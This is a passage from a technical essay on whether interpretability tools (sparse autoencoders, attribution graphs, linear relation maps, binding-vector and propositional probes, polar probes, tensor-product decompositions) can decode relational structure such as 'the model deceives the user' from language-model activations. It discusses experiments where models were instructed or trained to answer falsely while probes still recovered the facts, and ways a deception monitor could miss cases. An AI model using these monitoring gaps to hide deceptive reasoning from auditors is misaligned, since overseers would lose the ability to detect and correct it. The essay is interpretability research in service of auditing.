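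Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with four made-up features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE learned a general feature that switched off whenever the specific one was active. This gives the same accuracy with one active feature instead of two. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a feature that catches 95% of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%.

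This breaks the rule behind a type hierarchy. Even though Deceive ≤ Mislead, absorption could make the "misleads" feature fail to activate exactly when "deceives" is active. An auditor who has found and correctly labelled both features could still use the hierarchy to infer "misleads" from "deceives", but one who monitors only "misleads" would miss the deliberate cases.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

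SAE training starts from random numbers, so researchers can repeat it and change only those numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and matched the features of the two resulting dictionaries as closely as they could. They counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This threshold allows angles of up to about 45 degrees, which is loose for exact copies, but two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are very unlikely to be that close.

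By this standard, two 32,768-feature dictionaries for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two 131,072-feature dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some unshared features had convincing descriptions. The description of one feature, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865 out of 1, but the feature was almost perpendicular to its closest match in the other dictionary.

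Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and compared only decoder directions, which is a more lenient test. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features tended to track word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to the model's predictions. More training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8%.

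A low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE's features are reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million activations. For Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million activations reconstructed them almost as well, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million, 29% did. Repeating the training is a useful first check before an auditor makes a feature a node in a graph, and it takes little compute.

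### Concepts on circles and surfaces

Some concepts don't have a single direction at all. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If you number the days from 0 to 6, day *d* sits at roughly

(cos(2π*d*/7), sin(2π*d*/7))

in a plane within the activation space. Neither coordinate names a day. The angle does, and "very late on Monday" lands a little further towards Tuesday than "Monday" does.

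To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 such questions right, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation did. GPT-2 also had a circle but got only 8 of the 49 right, so finding such a shape doesn't prove that a model can calculate with it.

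These circles may be unusual. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 features and found few other shapes they could interpret, though they couldn't tell whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues have since found curved arrangements for age, temperature and colour in Llama 3.1 8B (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). They report that an SAE tends to cover a curve or surface with many features, each active on one part of it, and these parts often overlap considerably. A feature labelled "warm weather" might be active on one part of the temperature curve.

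This may also explain why SAEs differ between runs, since there are many ways to divide the same surface. Gerasimov and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the unstable features they found rarely reappeared individually but together occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run.

A conceptual graph can represent a circle with one type and several referents, as in `[Day: Monday]`, if the node stands for a group of features and the referent for a position among them. A concept that shades into others is harder to represent. If deceit shades into tact, the auditor has to decide where `[Deceive]` begins to apply, because projection doesn't allow partial matches.

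### A reply from larger dictionaries

The best recent evidence for fixed units comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They assume that every activation is a sum of a few basic features, which they call atoms. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, the list of atoms is unique in a strong sense. Any shorter list that describes the activations perfectly needs at least twice as many features for some input. They also prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common.

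If learned concepts come in units that a node can name, features in a small dictionary should survive in larger ones, and general features that disappear by splitting into more specific ones should eventually return. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

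Some lost features returned in larger dictionaries. In the 512-feature dictionary for Google's embedding model, one feature activated on nearly all words starting with "a". The 2,048-feature dictionary also had narrower features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general one activated on only 24% to 39% of those words. At 131,072 features, a general feature again activated on over 90% of them, alongside the narrower ones. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs have as many active features as the largest, which suggests that too tight a limit on active features causes much of the splitting.

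Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity wouldn't solve absorption. Peng and colleagues have larger dictionaries and a theory that made a surprising prediction, but they haven't yet tested it on the residual streams of chatbots. The 70% is also a share of a small dictionary, and amounts to about 3,000 features. Under the theory, these should be common features, and more common features were indeed more likely to persist. An auditor will often care about rare concepts, such as a particular way of deceiving a user, and the evidence that these have stable units is weaker.

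### Attribution graphs

Researchers already draw graphs whose nodes are features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from a particular prompt to its output. They first build a replacement model by swapping the multi-layer perceptrons for a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. This component has sparse features, much like an SAE's.

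The *circuit-tracer* software calculates the direct effect of each active feature and each word of the prompt on later features and on the possible next words. It also adds error nodes for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. Analysts then group features that seem to play the same role into supernodes and name each one. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping by comparing what influences each feature and what each feature influences.

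The result looks like a conceptual graph, but its links show causal influence, like the arrows in a wiring diagram. In Sowa's notation, a link by which "deceit" strengthens "harm" would be roughly

`[Feature: deceit]→(Raises)→[Feature: harm]`

This statement is about two parts of a network and includes no model or user, so a projection query for a system that misleads a person would find no match. "The model deceives the user" and "the user deceives the model" could produce attribution graphs with the same labels and links, unless some of the features encode who is deceiving.

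Labelling can discard those features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model receives the 50 most influential features and instructions for grouping them. The instructions strictly forbid groups based on grammatical or structural patterns, including syntactic roles, and tell the model to list those features as "Ungrouped". This is reasonable for a readable summary of topics, but an auditor who wants to know who deceives whom should check the ungrouped features first.

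*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) added an account of attention to attribution graphs. This should help with roles, because attention carries information from one word to another. The links in an attribution graph are still causal, showing which features contributed to an answer. They can support a relation graph, but someone still has to work out what those features represent about the model and the user.

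### What a label leaves out

People who built semantic networks had trouble with labels long before anyone trained an SAE. In his 1975 paper "What's in a Link", William Woods complained that researchers drew networks without defining what the links meant. A node linked to "telephone" and "black" might stand for the idea of a black telephone or for the claim that a certain telephone is black. In his 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", Drew McDermott mocked programmers who name a procedure "UNDERSTAND" and believe that it understands. He suggested renaming it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced.

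The same problem affects a node labelled `[Deceive]`. A reader knows that deceiving someone involves giving them a false belief, usually on purpose, but the program can use only what the vocabulary and rules contain, which may be just that Deceive ≤ Mislead. When the label comes from an SAE, the reader may also assume that the network represents everything the word implies.

Gerasimov and colleagues show that a convincing label for a feature is weak evidence that the network has learned a concept. They trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and the features could still get high scores for their automatic descriptions. This is presumably because even a random network gives different words different activations, so a feature can reliably track a word. The difference from a trained network appeared only when the SAEs were trained repeatedly, since few of the random network's features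 reappeared from run to run.

A label can also fit a feature's strongest examples and miss what else activates it. Peng and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "transform" in mathematics and also to Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, electrical transformers and the robots of the Transformers franchise. The label "transformation" would sound reasonable but miss some of these uses.

The usual reply to McDermott is that interventions can test labels, and that the programmers he criticized in 1976 rarely ran such tests. Moving the activation to the point on the weekday circle labelled "Monday" pushes the model towards answering "Wednesday" when the question asks for the day two days later. It would do so even if the researchers had labelled the point "G0034". This is evidence that the point represents Monday's place in the order of days, but not that the model associates it with other parts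 of what "Monday" means, such as going back to work.

The label "deceives" needs more tests because readers infer more from it. If amplifying a feature with that label makes a chatbot write dishonest replies, the feature might still represent deceit only as a topic, and the chatbot might be imitating con artists. To find out, you could suppress the feature in a situation where the chatbot would otherwise mislead someone, then check whether it becomes honest and can still summarise a novel about a swindler. A failed test would also be inconclusive. According to Bhalla and colleagues, changing one feature of a curved concept can push the activation off the curve, so the edit may fail even though the label is right.

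Interventions are least useful for finding cases in which a feature should have been active but wasn't. Chanin and colleagues used one to show that the "short" feature carried information about the first letter, but they knew where to look because anyone can check which words start with S. To find the gaps in a "deceives" feature the same way, an auditor would need an equally reliable list of cases in which the model was deceiving someone.

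## Can relations between entities be decoded from activations?

A feature labelled "deceives" can become a node in a relation graph, but an auditor also has to decode the links between nodes from the activations. Some decoders recover facts that a model learned in training, such as which instrument Miles Davis played. Others recover facts from the text the model has just read, such as who follows whom. An auditor checking whether a model is deceiving its user mostly needs facts about the current conversation, which are harder to test because they change from one text to the next.

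### One map per relation

When a language model reads "Miles Davis plays the", the activation at "Davis" comes to carry much of what the model has learned about him. Later layers then have to pick out the instrument. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one simple formula could replace those later layers:

*o* = *W*ᵣ*s* + *b*ᵣ

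Here *s* is the activation at the end of the subject's name, and *o* approximates the vector from which the model predicts the next word. The matrix *W*ᵣ and the vector *b*ᵣ depend only on the relation *r*, so the same matrix and vector should take Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Carol Jantsch to "tuba". The researchers estimated this map without training it. They calculated how small changes in *s* affect the model's final vector, averaged the result over eight examples, and scaled it up because it underestimated the changes in the final vector.

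They tested 47 relations, mainly on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, using only facts the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the model's own answer for most subjects. For "company CEO", no linear method agreed with the model more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The map did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. There may be too many such names for a model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

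The maps can also recover facts that the model doesn't output. If a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then begins the sentence a third time, GPT-J nearly always repeats "Oslo". On 11,891 such prompts, the model's top answer was true 2% of the time, while the map's top answer, read from the last mention of the subject, was true 54%.

A map that gives the right answers may still not represent the relation it is named after. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 79 relations, some chosen to overlap in meaning, by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable, with about 65% accuracy in any combination. The occupation map even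 did better on personal characteristics than the map made for them. Some of the overlap came only from spelling. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, because many superlatives start with the same token as the plain adjective.

Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "the country connected with this", and don't encode distinct relations. This also helps explain why they could compress 47 maps from a total of about 788 million numbers to a shared structure of under a million numbers and improve accuracy. The shared structure could produce a map for a new relation only if its training set had included a near-duplicate of that relation. Arithmetic was an exception, with 96% accuracy on new relations such as "plus 6".

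Suppose an auditor applies a map for "country of birth" to a woman who was born in Poland but became famous in France. If the map actually extracts "connected country", it could return either country. A conceptual graph can represent this ambiguity if the auditor labels the link with the broader relation. The question "Was she born in France?" then has no projection into the graph, because a specific relation can't map to a more general one. If the link were labeled "born in", the same question could get a false yes.

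These maps also can't represent "the model deceives the user", because a map for "deceives" would have to take "model" to the same victim in every conversation.

### Tags that tie words together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked for the name of Bob's city. No model could have learned this in training, so the link between Bob and Thailand has to be in the activations. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding vector, to the activation of each word:

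activation at "Bob" = *f*(Bob) + *b*(1)

activation at "Thailand" = *g*(Thailand) + *c*(1)

Alice gets the tag *b*(0) and France gets *c*(0). To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose tag has the same number as Bob's.

The tags are hard to isolate, but the difference between two of them is easier to estimate. Averaging over several hundred texts with different names cancels out the parts that depend on the names and leaves *b*(1) − *b*(0). Adding this difference at "Alice" and subtracting it at "Bob" should exchange their countries. It did so in LLaMA 30B, where accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 1%. Exchanging the countries' tags worked almost as well, and exchanging both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

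A tag works much like the letter *x* in the typed beta graph `x: Bob(x) lives-in-Thailand(x)`, because its only function is to link the two descriptions.

The tags are fairly general. With three pairs in the text, tags estimated from the same task gave 88% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Tags from a task about fruit gave 80%, tags from one about coloured shapes gave 71%, and tags from short biographies gave only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task for which the model bound entities differently.

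### Propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, turned this finding into a decoder that outputs statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). They worked with Tulu 2 13B and texts about two people. Each person has a country, an occupation and a favourite food, so a complete description has six statements. The decoder builds each statement in three steps:

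1. A separate probe for names, countries, occupations and foods checks every word's activation against a fixed list. It reports the best match, or nothing if no match is strong enough.
2. For each country, occupation or food, the decoder picks the name whose tag is most similar.
3. The list supplies the relation. Because Italy is a country, the statement has to be LivesIn.

To compare tags, the researchers needed to know which directions in the activation space carry them. They began with a text containing two pairs and moved the two names' tags to their midpoint, then did the same with the countries' tags. The model could no longer tell who lived where, so it chose the right country half the time. They then considered a small change *x* to one name and *y* to its country, with the opposite changes to the other pair. Let *F*(*x*, *y*) be the average probability of a correct answer after these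 changes. If *x* and *y* act as matching tags, *F* rises above 0.5. Instead of trying every possible *x* and *y*, the researchers calculated the second derivative

*H* = ∇ₓ∇ᵧ*F*(*x*, *y*),

which shows how strongly each direction for names matches each direction for countries. The 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, were enough. This is the binding subspace. The similarity of two words' tags is the product of their activations along these directions, with stronger directions counting for more.

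Feng and colleagues trained the decoder only on simple template sentences. They tested it on stories and Spanish translations that another model wrote from the same facts, and compared it with prompting Tulu about each person. In the table, "overlap" is the number of statements that appear in both the output and the truth, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Text | Probe: all six right | Probe: overlap | Asking: all six right | Asking: overlap |
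|---|---|---|---|---|
| templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish translations | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| templates, after "Always answer the opposite" | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| stories, after the same instruction | 55% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Spanish, with a model trained to answer wrongly | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

Almost half of the story graphs contained at least one error, despite an overlap of 0.90. Graphs with more statements would probably contain errors more often.

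When a random subspace of the same size replaced the binding subspace, the decoder never got all six statements right, even on templates. This counts against the eliminativist suspicion that the decoder does all the combining itself.

The results for misled models are the most encouraging for auditors. An instruction to answer falsely made the model's answers much less accurate but barely changed the probe's. Feng and colleagues infer that the model represents the text accurately even when its answers are false. But every correct statement was already in the text, so the probe may show only that the model encodes the statements, not that it represents them as true.

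They also tested gender bias, using texts in which, for example, the CEO is a woman. The model's answers and the probe were both more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype, but the probe was much less biased. Bias therefore seems to affect how the model binds words as well as how it answers, so an auditor can't assume that the model's internal representation is unbiased.

With three people in the text, the similarity measure no longer clearly separated the second person from the third. The decoder also can't handle relations between two people, because it infers the relation from what type of thing the other entity is. If "model" and "user" had matching tags, you would know that they belonged together but not who deceived whom. Feng and colleagues leave roles to future work.

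### Rows and columns

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after a list of people and foods. In a list of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B relied on position for groups near the beginning and end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the model relied more on the identity of the words. A decoder that uses only position tags would probably do worst in the middle of a long text.

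Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, looked at texts in which each entity has several relations. In one of them, Sean hails from Phoenix and resides in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin. You could record this in a table:

| | Relation 1: comes from | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
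| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

Dai and colleagues numbered the entities and relations in the order the text introduced them, then used a form of linear regression to predict both numbers from the activation at each city's name. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. When they plotted the activations along the two best directions, the cities formed a grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. Across 13 ways of arranging the facts in a text, the predicted numbers accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true ones.

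Disturbing the activations along these directions made the models' answers much less accurate, but disturbing them along random directions had little effect. On the gender test from the propositional-probe study, the method was 95% accurate when the text fitted the stereotype and 94% accurate when it didn't.

A cell has a fixed meaning only within one text. Row 2, column 2 is Berlin in this text and something else in the next, so the auditor needs a key that connects each number with a name or a relation. The directions also shift when the subject changes, such as from cities to occupations, though adding a constant vector for each cell corrects much of this. The numbers depend on meaning as well as order. Relations with similar meanings lie close together in the grid, which might make "lied to" and "misled" hard to tell apart.

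Dai and colleagues don't address the case where the same person appears in both a row heading and a cell. If Ana deceives Ben and Ben deceives Cara, Ben belongs in Ana's row and also needs a row of his own. A relation graph can easily represent this, but a grid needs a way to show that both entries are the same Ben. Their texts were synthetic, so it is unclear how well the grid applies to ordinary human writing.

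A model can also encode one fact in two ways. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3 32B descriptions of eight characters in turn, each with a trait such as honesty. At the end of each sentence, a probe could read both the current and the previous character's trait, but from nearly unrelated directions. An auditor who found only the direction for "this character is honest" would miss "the previous character is honest". The same happened when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters.

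Some models fail to keep two relations apart. Bogdan and Lindsey tested sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which encourage a model to store both relations at the word "food". Qwen3 32B did barely better than chance at recalling who did what. Most models were nearly perfect when each relation had its own sentence, so the difficulty was in storing or retrieving two relations at one word. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded even with the combined sentences. For the other models, a decoded graph that gets the relations wrong might still correctly show what the model represents.

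*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes probes for the contents of boxes as objects move in and out. In Llama 3.1 70B, the activations at the final token didn't consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. When facts change during a text, an auditor may therefore have to collect parts of the graph from the activations at many tokens and work out which parts are still current.

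### Distance and direction

The polar probe is the closest match to a relation graph, because it can decode links between two things of the same kind. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, look for a matrix *B* that places each entity at a point in a smaller space. If *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the activations for two entities, the difference between their points is

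*δ*ᵢⱼ = *B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ).

The length of this difference encodes whether a relation holds, and its direction encodes which one:

distance = ‖*δ*ᵢⱼ‖

match with relation *r* = (*δ*ᵢⱼ · *p*ᵣ) / (‖*δ*ᵢⱼ‖ ‖*p*ᵣ‖)

Here *p*ᵣ is a direction the probe learns for relation *r*. The match is the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is −1 when they are opposite.

A text might read "The pilot follows the teacher. The farmer is helped by the teacher." If "follows" is the direction (1, 0) and "helps" is (0, 1), an ideal probe could put the farmer at (0, 0), the teacher at (0, 1) and the pilot at (1, 1).

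| Pair | Difference | Distance | "follows" | "helps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pilot, teacher | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| teacher, pilot | (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| teacher, farmer | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| pilot, farmer | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Reversing a pair flips the sign, so the probe can distinguish "the pilot follows the teacher" from "the teacher follows the pilot". The last pair partly matches both relations, and only its longer distance shows that there is no link.

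The researchers used texts about five subjects: the order of mathematical variables, objects on a grid, people who follow or help each other, family trees and metro maps. They trained a separate probe for each subject on 30 graphs, with 20 descriptions of each, and tested it on 50 new graphs. Sentences tend to mention related things together, so the probe might have measured only how far apart the words were. To prevent this, the researchers added a list of all the entities at the end of the text and read the activations there.

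In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation with the true graph was about 0.80 for whether a relation exists and 0.50 to 0.70 for its type. These are rank correlations, which compare the order of the decoded values with the order of the true ones, so 0.80 doesn't mean that the probe got 80% of the links right. Probes trained on a network with random weights scored close to zero. Scores improved with model size and amount of training, which suggests that models learn the structure.

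The scores fell as the graphs grew. In graphs of people who follow or help each other, the case most like "the model deceives the user", adding just two entities cut the score for relation type by more than half. The probe worked fairly well with new wording, such as "assists" in place of "helps", but did considerably worse with new names. Even then it did much better than chance, so it hadn't simply memorised the names. Decoding worked for new combinations, as the structural view predicts, but the lower scores with new names and larger graphs are closer to the patchy success that eliminativists expect.

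Family trees don't fit the formula because adding directions gives the same result in any order. Moving from a child in the direction for "mother" and then "father" should lead to the mother's father, and the reverse order should lead to the father's mother, but both lead to the same point. Siblings don't fit either, because three sisters are all sisters of one another and no single direction can point both ways between two people. The researchers gave siblings no direction of their own. On metro maps, the distance between stations on different lines depends on the route through an interchange, so two stations can be close in a straight line but many stops apart. The probe may still work within small neighbourhoods of such graphs.

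Deception can also be one-to-many or mutual. If one model deceives two users, both users should be one step away from it in the same direction, and so at the same point. If the model and a user deceive each other, the two directions should be both opposite and identical. In the training data, the two relations would cancel to zero, the value for no relation. The researchers avoided such cases by generating social interactions on a grid, where nobody can follow or help more than one person.

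When the probe made larger errors about the type of a relation, the model tended to do worse on questions about the graph. Errors about existence showed no such connection. Pushing activations along a relation's direction also shifted the model's answers, which is some evidence that the model uses these directions.

### Who supplied which part of the graph

If the polar probe decodes the text about the pilot correctly, you can write the result as a conceptual graph:

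`[Pilot]→(Follows)→[Teacher]→(Helps)→[Farmer]`

Only part of this graph comes from the model.

| Part of the graph | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| the three boxes and their labels | the experimenters, who chose the occupations and listed them at the end of the text |
| the labels "Follows" and "Helps" | the experimenters, who trained the probe on graphs with these labels |
| which boxes have a link | distances between activations, plus a cut-off that someone has to choose |
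| the label and direction of each link | directions between activations |

The experimenters also told the model which occupations and relations to expect and asked it to work out the interactions. Leaving out these instructions lowered the scores only slightly.

Earlier decoders needed more input from experimenters. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used a probe to test statements about the contents of beakers. It supplied every candidate statement and specified which words' activations to read, so the probe only had to choose the best candidate. Propositional probes find the relevant words themselves but still choose from fixed lists. The linear maps can return any token in the model's vocabulary, but only after someone chooses the subject and the relation.

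None of these methods decodes a denial, so an auditor can't test the resulting graphs for contradictions without adding constraints. They also can't decode a relation that nobody listed. If the model represented the teacher as blackmailing the pilot, the polar probe could classify the two only as following, helping or unconnected.

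## Does the model compute with the structure that decoders find?

Most decoders so far show that someone can read a relation from a network's activations. But if the network doesn't use that relation, a graph containing it won't help an auditor predict what the network will do.

### How decoding and use come apart

A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe trained to tell nouns from verbs might only be tracking how common each word is.

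*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example of a network that encodes the right answer without using it. Suppose the correct answer *Z* is 0 or 1, and the network gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of *Z* − 2. The second score is −2 when *Z* is 0 and −1 when *Z* is 1, so anyone who reads it can work out *Z*. But both values are below answer 0's score, so the network always answers 0.

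Something similar happens in language models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials on which a model gave the wrong answer. In one condition, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer on 74% of these trials, 37 times the chance rate.

A network can also use information that probes mostly miss, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the network isn't using something. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer.

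In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses, for a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly on both flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only on their match to the probe and 1% for random ones. Even the effective edits didn't make the model honest, since in a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way.

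The gap between what decoders find and what the model uses also exists for relations. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines the link between a concept and its parent category, the relation that a type hierarchy records. Across four models, decoding accuracy ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9. Decoding accuracy was often reasonable for Qwen3 14B, but editing the decoded directions had little effect on its word predictions. An auditor could find Deceive ≤ Mislead in the activations of such a model and wrongly expect the model to apply it.

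### Binding by multiplication

McCoy, Soulos, Linzen and Smolensky make a much stronger case that a language model uses relational structure. Their account relies on tensor product representations, which bind a filler to a role by multiplying their vectors.

Suppose the vectors for the fillers "model" and "user" are (2, 1) and (1, 3), and those for the roles "deceiver" and "deceived" are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, which here gives a 2 × 2 grid. You represent a sentence by adding the grids for its bindings.

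| Binding | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| model ⊗ deceiver | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| user ⊗ deceived | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |
| sum: "the model deceives the user" | 3, 1 | 4, −2 |
| user ⊗ deceiver | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| model ⊗ deceived | 2, −2 | 1, −1 |
| sum: "the user deceives the model" | 3, −1 | 4, 2 |

In both sums, the first column is 3 and 4, the result of adding the two fillers and ignoring their roles. Only the signs in the second column show who deceives whom.

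To find the deceiver, you multiply each row of the first sum by (1, 1), number by number, add the results and divide by two. Row 1 gives (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 and row 2 gives (4 − 2) / 2 = 1, so the deceiver is (2, 1), the model. Doing the same with (1, −1) gives (1, 3), the user. With more roles, a similar calculation recovers every filler exactly, as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

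A network's activations are vectors, not grids, so the full formula has another step:

activation = *W*(Σ *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b*

Here *f* and *r* are the vectors for each filler and its role. The matrix *W* stretches and rotates the summed grid into a vector of the right length, and *b* shifts it. The resulting numbers may look patternless, but later layers can easily undo these changes.

This requires far fewer vectors than having a separate feature for each pairing of a filler with a role, the scheme that Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked. A thousand fillers and ten roles need 1,010 vectors instead of 10,000. It can also handle their example of John loving Mary while Bill hates Sally, as long as the roles specify the clause, as in "subject of the first clause".

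### Replacing activations with an equation

In their method, DISCOVER, McCoy and colleagues choose a set of roles and fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* so that the formula reproduces the network's activations as closely as possible. They then replace the activations with the formula's output and run the rest of the network. If the network's answers are still right, the formula has captured what the later stages need.

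They first tried this on small networks that reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the networks still gave the right output at least 99.98% of the time. When every letter had the same role, which made the formula ignore order, the networks did badly. But for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter, the formula without order worked fairly well. So the method can also detect that a network doesn't rely on order.

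The next experiment tested seven language models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. It used the activation at the full stop, where a model can gather information about the whole sentence. A separately trained decoder reconstructed every test sentence of the form "The spy helped the poet" from this activation. It did equally well with a formula that had roles for subject, verb and object. However, the decoder wasn't part of the language models, so this experiment doesn't show that they use the structure.

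The main experiment removed this weakness by letting GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, produce the answers. It had six tasks:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms
- predicting the output of short Python programs
- putting sentences into the passive
- changing sentences from past to present tense
- turning statements into questions

The researchers replaced the activations at every token of the problem in all 25 layers, leaving only those for the fixed instructions unchanged. The model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its normal level on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Without the replacement, the model got 76% of the syllogisms right and at least 94% on the other tasks.

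The most successful formula assumed that each token's activation encodes that token and all earlier ones. Its roles specified both the token being encoded and the token whose activation encodes it, such as "the subject noun, as encoded at the verb". Formulas that assumed each activation encodes only its own token did worse.

### Editing one binding at a time

Replacing everything shows that the formula contains enough information, but not that the model treats each binding as a separate part. To test whether it does, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the formula's vector for one binding from the model's own activations and added the vector for another. For example, changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34.

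Across 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, the average accuracy was 0.903. Some edits changed a filler, while others moved a filler to a different role. For example, moving "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" should make the model respond as if the economists were polite. Edits that moved an adjective like this worked 98% of the time. Swapping two numbers in an arithmetic expression, the same kind of change as swapping deceiver and deceived, also worked about 98% of the time.

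An edit might succeed by changing only a word's place in the sequence. The researchers checked this with pairs of sentences such as:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, the edit was meant to move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth, so that it described the librarian. The word order changes in the same way in both, but the grammar changes differently, because the librarian is the object of the verb in one sentence and part of a phrase describing the tutor in the other. If the edits changed only word order, each would have worked on either sentence. With phrases like "behind the tutor", the edit made for the sentence worked at least 94% of the time, and the edit made for the other sentence worked at most 7% of the time. With relative clauses, such as "who the professor stops",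 the edit made for the other sentence sometimes worked too, in one case 61% of the time. The model seems to use grammatical structure, but doesn't keep it entirely separate from word order.

The edits also show that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at its own token but spreads information about structure across tokens. Changing a filler only at its own token usually worked almost as well as changing every affected token, but doing the same for a role substantially lowered accuracy.

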